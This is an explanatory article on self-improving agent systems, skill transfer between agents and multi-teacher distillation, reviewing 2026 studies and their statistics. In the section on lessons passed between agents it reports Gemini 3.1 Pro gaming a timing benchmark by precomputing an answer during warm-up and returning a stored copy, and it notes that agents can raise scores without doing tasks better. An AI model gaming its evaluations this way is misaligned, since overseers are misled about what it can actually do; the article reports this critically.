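The researchers ran each method five times and report medians. In programming, the hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot test, where 1 means solving every task. The Darwin Gödel Machine had improved from 0.142 to 0.307 with a prompt designed for programming, so the more general system gained about as much without such a prompt.

The other two tasks shared a single run of 100 rounds. In paper review, the agent reads a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference and predicts whether the conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns by reinforcement learning. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write a reward that would get the robot's body as high off the ground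 as possible. Simply rewarding height produces a robot that stands tall and scores 0.348. The robot has to learn to jump to score higher.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 |
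| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt rewritten for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero in paper review because it failed to give its answers in a form that the scoring program could read, which Zhang and colleagues call an "interface failure", so the score does not measure how well its language model could judge papers. Guessing would score about 0.5, and one evolved agent that accepted 99 per cent of papers was right 49 per cent of the time. Fixing the format could therefore account for about 0.5 of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710, which leaves about 0.2 for better judgment. A more demanding comparison is the reviewer that people designed for an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, which scored 0.630. The hyperagents' median was higher, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.590 to 0.750, includes that score.

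The same caution applies to the zeros in the two ablations, the versions with one component removed. A median of zero means the typical run never learned to give a readable answer. At least one run without an archive did, since the confidence interval for that version reaches 0.560. So the ablations are good evidence that an editable meta agent and an archive help a system learn to give readable answers, and weaker evidence that they make it a better reviewer afterwards. The robot task provides clearer evidence because the weakened versions mostly scored above zero, though there too the starting agent's main problem was code that failed to run. The paper reports all four gaps as significant at the 5 per cent level. If each run counts once, the exact two-sided form of the test it used cannot give a p-value below 6.25 per cent with five pairs, so the analysis must have used a one-sided or approximate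 form.

Rewriting the older system's prompt by hand closed most of the gap, and the hyperagents' remaining lead was not significant on either task. But the hyperagents produced on their own what a person had to supply to the older system for each new subject. They also nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often got stuck on rewards that made it stand tall.

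### Measuring the ability to improve

These scores show that the task agents improved. To test whether the meta agents had improved as well, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and produces up to k new versions, while M itself stays fixed. Then

imp@k = (test score of the best new version) − (test score of A).

The researchers pick the best version by its score on a separate set of validation tasks. If A scores 0.10 and the best of 50 new versions scores 0.45, imp@50 is the difference, 0.35. Starting two meta agents from the same A is close to the test for improvers that Liu and colleagues describe, although an evolved meta agent may call the language model more often in each round.

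The new subject was the grading of solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agent sees a problem, a proposed solution and grading guidelines, and must give the grade that a human expert gave, choosing from four. From each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards, the researchers took one hyperagent. They did not simply take the highest scorer. They chose the agent whose descendants had improved on it most, using

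G = average of (descendant's score − agent's score) × 0.6ᵈ,

where d is the number of generations between the two. A descendant that scores 0.2 higher two generations later adds 0.072 to the sum being averaged. The discount favors agents that produce good descendants quickly.

A hyperagent contains a task agent and a meta agent, and either could be the source of the benefit. The researchers therefore transferred each agent separately, pairing it with the initial version of the other. The table lists imp@50 for each run in ascending order.

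| Part transferred | Five runs | Median |
|---|---|---:|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Only the task agent | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the first and third rows start from the same task agent and use the same language models, and their scores do not overlap. A procedure for making improvements transferred from one subject to another, as code that anyone can copy. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of 0.0 in the same subject.

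It is harder to tell how general the procedure's ability to improve agents is. The starting task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so a meta agent first had to notice and fix that. According to one evolved grader's instructions, about 35 per cent of solutions were fully correct, so an agent with the right format would score roughly 0.35 by giving every solution full marks. Comparing the evolved graders with a starting agent whose format alone had been fixed would show how much of the remaining gain came from better grading. The two tasks are also more similar than they sound, since reviewing a paper and grading a proof both involve reading a technical argument and choosing a verdict from a short list.

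### The tools the agents built

The researchers attribute the transfer to general tools that the meta agents had written for themselves. Nobody had asked for any of these tools, which included:

- a memory file with dated notes on what had worked and why;
- a performance tracker, which stored the scores of each generation and computed whether they were rising;
- a program that read earlier test results and summarized the failures before the next change;
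- a check for lopsided answers, which raised a warning if a reviewer accepted or rejected nearly everything;
- instructions that called for bold changes early in a run and cautious ones near the end.

The memory file from one run shows how they were used together. It records that generation 55 judged 63 per cent of papers correctly but rejected too many, and that generation 64 was better balanced, with 61 per cent accuracy. Generation 66 then accepted 94 per cent of papers, and accuracy fell to 52 per cent. The next entry attributed the drop to an overcorrection in the previous generation and set out stricter criteria for rejection.

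The meta agent applied similar lessons to the task agents. In generation 39 of one run, it told the paper reviewer to be "rigorous and critical", which did not work reliably. By generation 54 it had concluded that a set procedure works better than telling the reviewer what attitude to take, and it had the reviewer list a paper's weaknesses before applying explicit decision rules. After the meta agent wrote down which variables the simulator provides for the robot task, the reward functions no longer failed by referring to variables that did not exist.

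Such tools plausibly explain the transfer. A meta agent that reads test results will soon discover that every answer is unreadable, whereas one with only a vague instruction may spend 50 rounds changing something else. But Zhang and colleagues base this explanation on reading the code. They did not measure imp@50 again with the memory or the tracker removed, so nobody knows which tools mattered.

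### Do the gains compound?

If better improvers build still better improvers, gains should compound from one run to the next. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, with the meta agent free to keep changing. Runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (confidence interval 0.550 to 0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680) for runs that started from scratch. The difference was not statistically significant. With five runs in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small real advantage, but it offers little support for compounding.

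Together with the earlier test, this result suggests that the transferred procedure mainly saves time. With the meta agent fixed, transferred hyperagents had already reached 0.630 after 50 rounds. When they had 200 rounds and could keep improving their own methods, the median was only 0.01 higher. A system that starts from scratch and can edit its own meta agent reaches about the same score within 200 rounds. These were separate runs, so the comparison is rough, but compounding gains should have produced a larger lead.

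The paper argues that gains get harder as scores rise, so a small lead among high scores may mean more than its size suggests. It also shows that the system can build on good work by people. Starting from a transferred meta agent and ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by other researchers, the system raised accuracy on the full set of graded solutions from 0.561 to 0.601. The new grader was better at recognizing partly correct and nearly correct solutions, but slightly worse at recognizing fully correct ones. The average size of its errors fell only slightly, from 0.178 to 0.175.

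Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Scores levelled off within a few hundred rounds, which they suspect happened because the tasks and scoring were fixed. They also point out that the paper-review task measures agreement with past decisions, not the quality of reviews, and that a language model may remember some of those decisions because they are public. The robot experiments used one robot and two tasks. Keeping the test tasks hidden also doesn't stop an agent from finding ways to raise its score during the search without doing the task better.

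### A partial replication, and two possible ceilings

The closest thing to a replication is *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), by another group, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues. They kept the hyperagent design but switched to the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents. This method judges an agent by the results of its whole line of descendants, because the agent's own score is a poor guide to what they will achieve. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) presents the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

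Iacob and colleagues repeated the robot experiment with a different language model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. With a fixed walking task, the average score on the jumping test was 0.306, and three of five runs produced a robot that jumped. When the walking task gradually became harder, as an obstacle in the robot's path grew, the average was 0.365 and all five runs produced jumping. They conclude that they matched the original result at about a quarter of the cost, but only the version with the changing task came close to the original score of 0.372. The fixed version, which is nearer to the original design, scored lower than a robot that stands tall, though the different model and search method may also have contributed. The experiment confirms that practice on walking can help with jumping, but it does not test whether a meta agent's methods transfer to a new subject.

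In the robot task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet both rewrote the agents and wrote the reward functions, but the score came from the robot's movements in the simulator. This weakens an objection in the blog post *Self-Improving Hyperagents*, which praises the openness of the logs but criticizes the use of models from the same family as both generator and judge in that task.

Iacob and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an agent selected by a fixed test can improve only as far as the test can tell better agents from worse ones. In a companion article, *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), they report that in long searches with fixed scoring, all the leading candidates eventually looked about the same. Their own system adds a second agent that reviews code. The reviewer stays fixed for a period, then a challenger replaces it if the challenger better matches known verdicts on a separate set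 of code changes. The system then deletes all the old reviewer's scores, so it never compares agents by two different standards.

They tested this on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, with GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than those in the earlier experiments. At its low-effort setting, the model solved 68.8 per cent of the test tasks with a standard harness, 75.0 with a harness evolved under fixed scoring and 82.1 with one evolved alongside a reviewer. The two searches did about equally well at first, but then the one with fixed scoring stopped finding improvements. This is good evidence that fixed scoring was one of the things that limited the search. The method raises the limit on improvement but doesn't remove it, because replacement reviewers still have to agree with a fixed set of verdicts.

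The frozen language model may impose another limit. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) note that if a score cannot exceed 1 and an agent is already at 0.6, its future gains can total at most 0.4, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. They also assume that for any given model weights, there is a best result that no harness can beat. Rewriting the harness can bring new solutions within reach, for example when an agent writes a testing tool that lets it check changes it could not check before. Progress might therefore speed up for a while, but it still has to level off at or below the model's limit. They propose testing this by holding the model fixed and adding abilities to the harness one at a time, but they have not run the experiment.

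They do cite an experiment by Xue and Yang that fits the argument. A strong model that designed its own improvement process did better than systems with a fixed process, but a medium-strength model did worse. Being able to rewrite its own methods seems to help a model most when it can already produce good changes to them. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that also tries to raise the model's limit by updating the weights along with the harness.

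## Written skills handed from one agent to another

The hyperagents wrote their notes on what had worked in plain text, so an agent with a different harness could read them too. Agents can also write such notes during ordinary work, but the notes may not help another agent much if it has different tasks or runs on a different model.

### How an agent writes and reuses a skill

The idea goes back at least to Voyager (2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft and saved the programs it wrote to a library for later use. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain version of the method to compare different kinds of skill. After each task, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a skill with a short description and a body. The body of a text skill lists the steps and any quirks of the software, while the body of a code skill is a Python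 function that takes details such as names and dates as inputs.

After emailing a sales report to a manager, an agent might write a skill with the description "Find a file and email it to a contact" and a body noting that the email program refuses large attachments. When the next task arrives, the harness compares its wording with the stored descriptions and puts the five closest skills into the agent's context. It compares them using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness doesn't compare the bodies, so a vague description can keep a good skill from being retrieved. The agent also writes skills after tasks it failed, so a close match may contain a bad procedure.

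Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Synergy*, deal with this by estimating how useful each stored record has been. After a task, a separate model reads the messages that follow, rates the result as r = −1, 0 or 1, and gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. For every stored record that the agent had in its context, the system then updates an estimate Q:

Q ← (1 − αc)Q + αcr,

where α sets the speed of change. With α = 0.2 and c = 0.5, a record with Q = 0.4 rises to 0.46 after a success and falls to 0.26 after a failure. Later searches favor records with a high Q as well as a close match, with a bonus for records that agents have rarely tried. The method is rough, because every record in the context gets the same update, including any that the agent ignored.

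### From practice tasks to new ones

Other systems rewrite the skill itself after each round of practice. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, describe these systems with a single rule. The agent attempts practice tasks with the current skill sₜ, and a language model E uses the feedback Fₜ to write a candidate, s′ₜ = E(sₜ, Fₜ). Then

sₜ₊₁ = s′ₜ if the candidate passes a check, and sₜ otherwise.

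Methods check edits to written skills in different ways. SkillOpt, for example, keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a separate set of validation tasks.

Piao and colleagues tested five such methods and a sixth in which the model writes a skill once and never revises it. Every method used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and the same agent. The tasks came from six benchmarks covering spreadsheets, software bugs, scientific visualization, clinicians' health questions, clinical-trial data and bioinformatics. Most benchmarks had 40 practice tasks and 20 validation tasks, and each had 17 to 40 test tasks. No method had access to the test tasks until it had chosen its final skill.

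Test tasks can be harder than practice tasks, so a lower test score doesn't by itself show that a skill has failed to carry over. Piao and colleagues therefore measure both scores against the same agent with no skill, and define

retention = (gain on test tasks) − (gain on practice tasks).

On spreadsheets, SkillOpt raised the practice score from 42.5 to 67.5 per cent, a gain of 25 points, and the test score from 27.5 to 40.0 per cent, a gain of 12.5 points. Retention is the test gain minus the practice gain, which here is −12.5 points. A value of zero or more means the whole practice gain carried over to the test.

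The six methods produced 36 results, one for each method on each benchmark, and in 21 of them the skill improved the practice score. Of those 21, 5 kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. Their average gain was 8.4 points in practice and 4.5 on the test. Spreadsheet skills kept a third of their gain on average, while skills for health questions kept nearly all of theirs, even though the test questions came from medical specialties that were absent from practice. Some shrinkage is to be expected, since some of the skills that scored well in practice did so partly by chance.

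The exact counts are less certain than the general pattern. The clinical-trial and bioinformatics benchmarks share their practice tasks, so each method's final skill for them is counted twice. The skill from the EvoSkill method is one of the 5 that kept all of their practice gain (on clinical-trial data) and one of the 3 that kept none (on bioinformatics). It gained one task out of 40 in practice and one out of 17 on the clinical-trial test. It is clearer that rewriting can do harm, since in 10 of the 36 results the agent did worse on the test tasks with the skill than without one.

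All of this is near transfer. A spreadsheet skill was tried on new spreadsheets and never on software bugs.

### Rules that are too broad

Two edits from one SkillOpt run on the shared clinical and bioinformatics tasks show how the loss can happen. In the second round, SkillOpt added general checks, such as confirming that all required files exist. The practice score rose by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. In the ninth round, SkillOpt changed the skill's instruction from creating a summary file when one is required to creating one for every task. The practice score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5, each a change of about two tasks.

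An editor that sees only failed attempts can easily make this mistake. If some attempts failed because a summary file was missing, requiring the file in every task fixes them, but those failures don't show where the requirement would be wrong. Other skills hard-coded the names of columns or output files, as if every task used the same ones. Piao and colleagues call this "skill overfitting". They read the skills for examples and did not count how often each fault occurred.

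A careful reader can identify many bad skills but, it seems, few bad edits. The researchers had the language model GPT-5.6-Sol score finished skills without seeing any results. In 108 of 126 pairs of skills for the same benchmark, the higher-scored skill also did better on the test tasks. The model was much worse at predicting the effects of 45 single edits. The correlation between its predictions and the real changes was 0.39 for spreadsheets and about zero for the clinical and bioinformatics tasks. It predicted that both of the SkillOpt edits would do harm.

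A developer therefore has to test an edit by running it. Even that test is imprecise with only 20 validation tasks, because each is worth 5 points. On software bugs, the agent using the final skill from GEPA, another of the methods, scored 10 points higher than the agent with no skill on the validation tasks, but only 2.5 points higher on the test tasks.

### Storing a guide instead of a skill

Piao and colleagues propose a remedy called Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), which stores a guide to writing skills rather than the skills themselves. The guide's six parts cover reading the task, choosing tools, writing a procedure, checking the result, finding what went wrong and repairing it. For each new task, the model reads the guide and the task's files, writes a skill for that task alone, and discards it afterwards. The temporary skill can therefore include a detail such as "the dates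 are in column C" without affecting work on the next spreadsheet.

When a practice task fails, the model traces the failure to one part of the guide and rewrites only that part. GSO keeps the edit if

(tasks fixed) − 2 × (tasks broken) > 0

on the validation tasks. An edit that fixes three tasks and breaks one passes, and an edit that fixes two and breaks one does not. The table gives the test scores in per cent.

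| Tasks | No skill | Best earlier method | GSO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spreadsheets | 27.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Software bugs | 17.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 |
| Clinical-trial data | 58.8 | 64.7 | 76.5 |
| Bioinformatics | 43.5 | 43.5 | 60.9 |
| Scientific visualization | 58.3 | 61.4 | 70.0 |
| Health questions | 23.9 | 32.4 | 36.7 |

GSO has the highest score in every row, but it also gets more help at test time. Its agent writes a skill with the task in front of it, checks its own output and may retry once, while agents using the other methods do none of this. The retry alone could explain much of the lead. Piao and colleagues say that the comparison is between whole methods and cannot show which part of GSO produces the gain. The gain in scientific visualization is hard to attribute to practice, because on the practice tasks GSO scored 5 points below the agent with no skill, but on the test tasks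 it scored 11.7 points above. To separate the causes, one could give the other methods the same check and retry, and run GSO without editing its original human-written guide.

### Skills for whole tasks and for parts of tasks

Skills may also carry over better if each covers a smaller part of a task. Feng and colleagues compared an agent that writes one skill for each task with an agent that splits each task into subtasks and writes a skill for each subtask. For example, emailing a sales report and booking a meeting may both include looking up a contact. The researchers used 11 models and 809 tasks from three benchmarks, which cover everyday apps, office documents and data science. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

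| Agent | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Works on whole tasks | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Works on subtasks | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Whole-task skills lowered the average and subtask skills raised it, though not by much. To check whether the skills caused the difference, rather than the agent's way of working, Feng and colleagues gave the subtask skills to the whole-task agent. It did better on all three benchmarks with these skills than with its own.

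The effects behind these averages varied widely between models. On the everyday apps, whole-task text skills raised Qwen3-235B's score from 7.4 to 18.0 per cent, while whole-task code skills cut GPT-OSS-120B's from 27.3 to 1.0 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B accounts for nearly half of the average loss from whole-task code skills.

Since the agent builds its library as it works, task order and luck can affect what it learns. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on four models with the tasks in a different order and with shorter instructions on how to write skills, and their conclusions held.

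They also looked for a way to predict from its text whether a skill will be useful. They multiply two quantities, both based on the similarity between the skill and the descriptions of the tasks. Specificity is the chance that the skill is closer to its nearest task than two randomly chosen tasks are to each other. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance is spread over the N tasks:

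abstractness = exp(H)/N,

where H is the entropy of the similarities after rescaling them to sum to one. A skill equally relevant to every task scores 1, and a skill relevant to only a quarter of them, equally, scores 0.25. "Check your work" would do well on abstractness and badly on specificity. A procedure for one company's March invoices would do the reverse.

Feng and colleagues sorted tasks into ten groups by the average product for the skills the agent had retrieved. Success rose almost steadily from the lowest group to the highest, but this could be because tasks that resemble many others are easier. The researchers also split a library into high-scoring and low-scoring halves and ran the same tasks with each. The agents did better with the high-scoring half, which is stronger evidence that the skills themselves made a difference.

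### A fresh agent with another agent's experience

Nie and colleagues gave an agent a collection of records from runs it had not taken part in, and compared it with an identical agent that had no records. On the OneMillion Benchmark, which covers law, finance, healthcare, industry and natural science, the agent with the records scored 48.44 on average, compared with 20.64 for the agent without them. It received a negative score, meaning that it did worse than if it had done nothing, on 3.78 per cent of tasks, compared with 21.28 per cent for the other agent.

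The gain is large, and it appeared in all five fields. Nie and colleagues conclude that the records contain reusable strategies and not memorized answers, but the experiment can't establish this. The records came from earlier runs on the same benchmark, and they do not report keeping the test tasks out of those runs, so the new agent may have received notes on the same tasks it then attempted. The result does show that stored experience helps an agent that did not produce it, but not how much it helps with unfamiliar tasks.

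Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Beyond Final Scores*, giving the recipient different tasks. They gave seven models engineering and research problems in four categories, with 2 to 12 hours for each problem. In each category, every model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on one source task. New runs of the same model then attempted other problems in that category, 19 in all, with only this file to help them. Average scores rose for five of the seven models, by as much as 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell slightly for the other two.

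DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most from the lessons and had the lowest scores without them. The main advice in its notes was to check the task's constraints and to return to the last good version after a failure. Thirteen of its 57 runs scored zero without the notes, and none did with them. One of its files came from a task of choosing training data, where the agent had spent six rounds pursuing an apparent improvement that was only noise in a 50-question test. The advice in the file was to measure the noise before trusting a result. With this file, DeepSeek's average score rose by 0.26 on a quite different problem, running a language model as an online service.

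More specific advice in a file of lessons could mislead an agent or pass on a way of cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 learned from its source task to store results for reuse, then spent six rounds trying this on a problem where almost every input was new. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned from its source task a trick for satisfying the scoring program. When a later problem asked for a faster way to compute a digital fingerprint of some data, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.62, but the computation was no faster.

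Summarized lessons worked better than the full record of the experience. When Li and colleagues gave three of the models access to the complete files from the source run instead of the lessons, the average gain of 0.035 became a loss of 0.007. The files contained more information, but the agents had to decide for themselves what to open and reuse.

### From strong models to weaker ones

A company might want to write its skills with an expensive model and use them with a cheap one. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Skill Transfer* that this often fails. A spreadsheet skill published by Anthropic raised GPT-5.4's score on a set of spreadsheet tasks from 59.0 to 67.5 per cent, but lowered the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's score from 48.0 to 39.5. In six of the eight combinations of weaker model and task type that the researchers tried, the unmodified skill was worse than no skill.

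Lan and colleagues suspected that the strong model was adding steps that the skill left out. After editing a workbook, for example, a careful agent reopens it and checks the changed cells. In one attempt, a weaker agent stopped once the workbook had recalculated without an error. To find such gaps, they had both agents attempt the same tasks and used a language model to turn each attempt into a list of labelled steps. A second model compared the lists for steps that the weaker agent had skipped, done badly or done in the wrong order, and a third edited the skill to spell out those steps. After up to six rounds, the researchers kept the version that did best on validation tasks.

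The revised skill beat both the original and no skill in all eight combinations. On spreadsheets, GPT-4.1-mini solved 15.5 per cent of tasks with no skill, 25.5 with the original and 48.5 with the revised version. The smallest improvement over no skill was 1.5 points, or one question on a 70-question test.

Lan and colleagues also measured how closely the weaker agent followed the strong agent's procedure. They matched the two agents' lists of steps, adding 1 for each unmatched step and between 0 and 1 for each matched pair, depending on how well the labels agreed. The distance is the lowest possible total divided by the number of steps in both lists, so two five-step lists with a total of 4 have a distance of 4/10, or 0.4. The revised skills reduced this distance in most cases, which the researchers take as a sign that they had closed the gap in procedure. But the original spreadsheet skill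 had already cut GPT-5.4-mini's distance from 0.227 to 0.111 while making it solve fewer tasks, so an agent can go through much the same steps as a stronger one and still get them wrong.

The revised skills also helped the stronger model, GPT-5.4, whose spreadsheet score rose from 67.5 per cent with the original skill to 76.5 with the version written for GPT-4.1-mini and 81.3 with the version for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4 had presumably been taking the steps missing from the original only some of the time. Some of the apparent benefit of adapting skills to weaker models may therefore come from filling gaps in the original.

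Some of the improvement carried over to a related task, answering questions about tables. GPT-4.1-mini scored 69.2 per cent with the revised spreadsheet skill and 44.4 per cent with the original, while GPT-5.4-mini gained only 2 points. The original skill often made weaker models perform worse, so comparing the revised skill with no skill would better measure how much it helped.

### Lessons from several models, or from one's own attempts

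The findings of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whose experience an agent should use. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, found that skills drawn from several models' attempts led to a test accuracy of 73.1 per cent, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 per cent for skills drawn from any single model's attempts. Li and colleagues found that models did better with their own lessons than with another model's.

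Belikova and colleagues used 382 workplace tasks, such as extracting a table from a bank statement, each labelled in advance with the skills it needs. Their system collects attempts, looks for repeated failures, revises the skill and adopts the new version only if it does better than the old one by a set margin on validation tasks. It then tests the skill on other tasks with the same label, so it measures near transfer.

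Li and colleagues compared only two models, GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0, on the 19 problems from their main experiment. Each received either its own lessons or the other's. The table shows the change in average score compared with having no lessons.

| Model doing the task | Its own lessons | The other model's lessons |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | −0.012 |
| LongCat-2.0 | −0.021 | −0.049 |

LongCat's own lessons still harmed its performance, but less than another model's lessons did. The difference of 0.028 could also be due to chance. Across all 36 problems, LongCat's best score in three runs was on average 0.10 higher than its mean score, which implies that its score on a problem typically varies by about 0.12 from run to run. Averages over 19 problems and three runs would then differ by about 0.02 by chance. GLM's difference of 0.052 is less likely to be due to chance, but it comes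 from one model receiving lessons from only one other.

The two results may not conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues changed which model wrote the skill but kept the amount of experience fixed at one run on one source task, with no revision or testing before use. Belikova and colleagues compared lessons from one model with lessons pooled from many. The pool included attempts by all the models, so it probably included the receiving model's own. Both results could hold if a model does best with pooled lessons, less well with its own, and worst with those of a single other model.

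Such an order would make sense, because notes from a single run mix facts about the task with the habits of the model that wrote them. If five models all lose data when they save a file in a certain format, the format is probably the problem, and a warning about it should help any model. But if only one model often fails to save, a rule about saving may just distract another. A model that reads its own notes at least has the habits they were written for. Testing each revision, as Belikova and colleagues do, would also remove some of the advice that doesn't help other models.

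Variety of tasks seems to help in a similar way, though less reliably. Belikova and colleagues tested five skill-writing systems, each after practice on one task and after practice on five. Hermes's test score fell by 1.4 points after one task and rose by 18.0 after five. Two of the other four systems also did better with five tasks than with one, but two did worse.

Even a good skill can be wrong for the recipient's job. Project managers use PDF files mainly to prepare summaries, while data scientists extract data from them. Belikova and colleagues developed a separate PDF skill for each role, using that role's tasks. On new tasks for the same role, the skills raised scores by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. Swapping the two skills lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. GLM and LongCat shared lessons across different tasks as well as different models, which may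 be another reason the sharing went badly.

The two studies also differ in their findings on whether weaker models make good sources. Belikova and colleagues report that skills drawn from weaker models' attempts transferred better than those from stronger models, perhaps because failures show more of what can go wrong. In the other study, GLM lost all its gains when it used lessons from LongCat, the weaker model. A further experiment could give GLM a file of the same length drawn from several models' runs on the same source tasks, in one version with GLM's own run and in another without it. This would separate the benefit of pooling runs from the benefit of including GLM's own.

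## Specialist models merged into one by distillation

A written skill can pass on only what somebody can put into words. Distillation instead trains a student model to match a teacher's outputs, which changes the student's weights. Developers first used it mainly to improve small models. In 2026 it also became a common way to combine models that had trained separately, such as copies A and B from the opening example, one trained on arithmetic and the other on booking travel.

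### Learning from a teacher's text

The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. The probabilities contain more information, but the answers are easier to work with because a developer needs only the text.

In the best-known demonstration, from 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned much smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate solutions written by its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. One of these distilled models beat its base model at every number of attempts tested by Yue and colleagues. The distilled models have since become standard starting points for other experiments.

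As in any SFT, the student practises on text that it did not write, but when it works alone it has to continue its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. For the sum of the primes below 20, the teacher's solutions go from "28 + 13" to "41". If the student writes "42", it has to continue from a mistake that its training may never have included. A student with a 1 per cent chance at each step of entering a situation unlike its training will do so at least once in 63 per cent of 100-step solutions. Long solutions by a reasoning model do include some mistakes and corrections, but the student may make different mistakes from the teacher's.

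On-policy distillation avoids the mismatch because the student generates the attempts. The teacher only computes the probabilities it would have given to the next token at each position in them.

### A grade for every token

The usual measure of disagreement is the KL divergence that Huan and colleagues used to compare a trained model with its base. With the student's probabilities as p and the teacher's as q, it is called the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence:

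D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

Training tries to make it small, averaged over the positions in the student's attempts.

Suppose that after "28 + 13 =" only the tokens "41" and "42" are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, for which the unit is the nat, the reverse divergence is

0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

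The forward divergence swaps the two models:

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The two measures penalize different errors. If the teacher's probability for "42" fell to 0.001, the reverse divergence would jump to 2.76, while the forward divergence would rise only to 0.69. The reverse divergence weights each disagreement by the student's probability, so it is large when the student often writes what the teacher would almost never write. The forward divergence is large when the student rarely writes something the teacher often writes. Both are zero when the models agree, so the choice matters most when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) calls the reverse version "mode-seeking" because it concentrates the student on the continuations the teacher rates most probable.

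Many systems save computation by grading only the token the student wrote. That token's grade is log q − log p, which is +0.59 for "41" and −1.61 for "42". This student writes each token half the time, so the average grade is −0.51, the negative of the reverse divergence.

In reinforcement learning (RL), every token of an attempt shares one score. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with distillation, where each token gets its own score. If an attempt adds correctly up to 58 and gets only the last step wrong, a good teacher gives a low score mainly to the wrong total, so the student learns much more from a single attempt than it would in RL. Distillation also doesn't need a group of attempts to compare or a program to check the answer.

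The teacher does not need to be able to solve the problem. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) had teachers attempt each mathematics problem four times. Students distilled on problems the teacher failed all four times ended up about as good as students distilled on problems it solved every time. Li and colleagues conclude that the student learns a way of reasoning more than particular answers. However, the grade measures how closely the student resembles the teacher, so the student also scores well when it copies the teacher's confident mistakes.

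### How DeepSeek-V4 combines its experts

Lambert and Timbers describe a change in how developers finish their models. In 2025 the centrepiece was large-scale RL for reasoning, and by 2026 developers were training many specialists and merging them back into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, sets out one such pipeline:

1. DeepSeek trains a base model to predict text, on more than 32 trillion tokens.
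2. For each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent work or following instructions, it fine-tunes a separate expert on high-quality examples from that domain.
3. Each expert then practises by RL, with prompts and rewards chosen for its domain. Where no simple program can check the result, a model judges attempts against a written rubric, and RL trains this judge too.
4. A single student attempts prompts from all the domains, and the experts grade its tokens.

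DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for short and long reasoning, using different penalties on length. More than ten teachers take part in the last step, which replaced the mixed RL that DeepSeek had used for its previous model. The student minimizes

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ D(π_θ‖π_Eᵢ),

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is expert i and wᵢ is the weight given to that expert. As written, the formula compares the student with every expert. The report explains that the student should learn from whichever expert suits the task, so the mathematics expert guides it on mathematics. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a stricter rule for a different model, with twelve specialists and exactly one of them assigned to each prompt. Adding more specialists then does not add to the cost of grading.

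*DeepSeek-V4* compares the full probabilities over the vocabulary, because the shortcut of grading only the token written gives noisy estimates that often make training unstable. Storing probabilities for more than 100,000 tokens at every position would take far too much space, so DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal state and recomputes the probabilities as needed during training.

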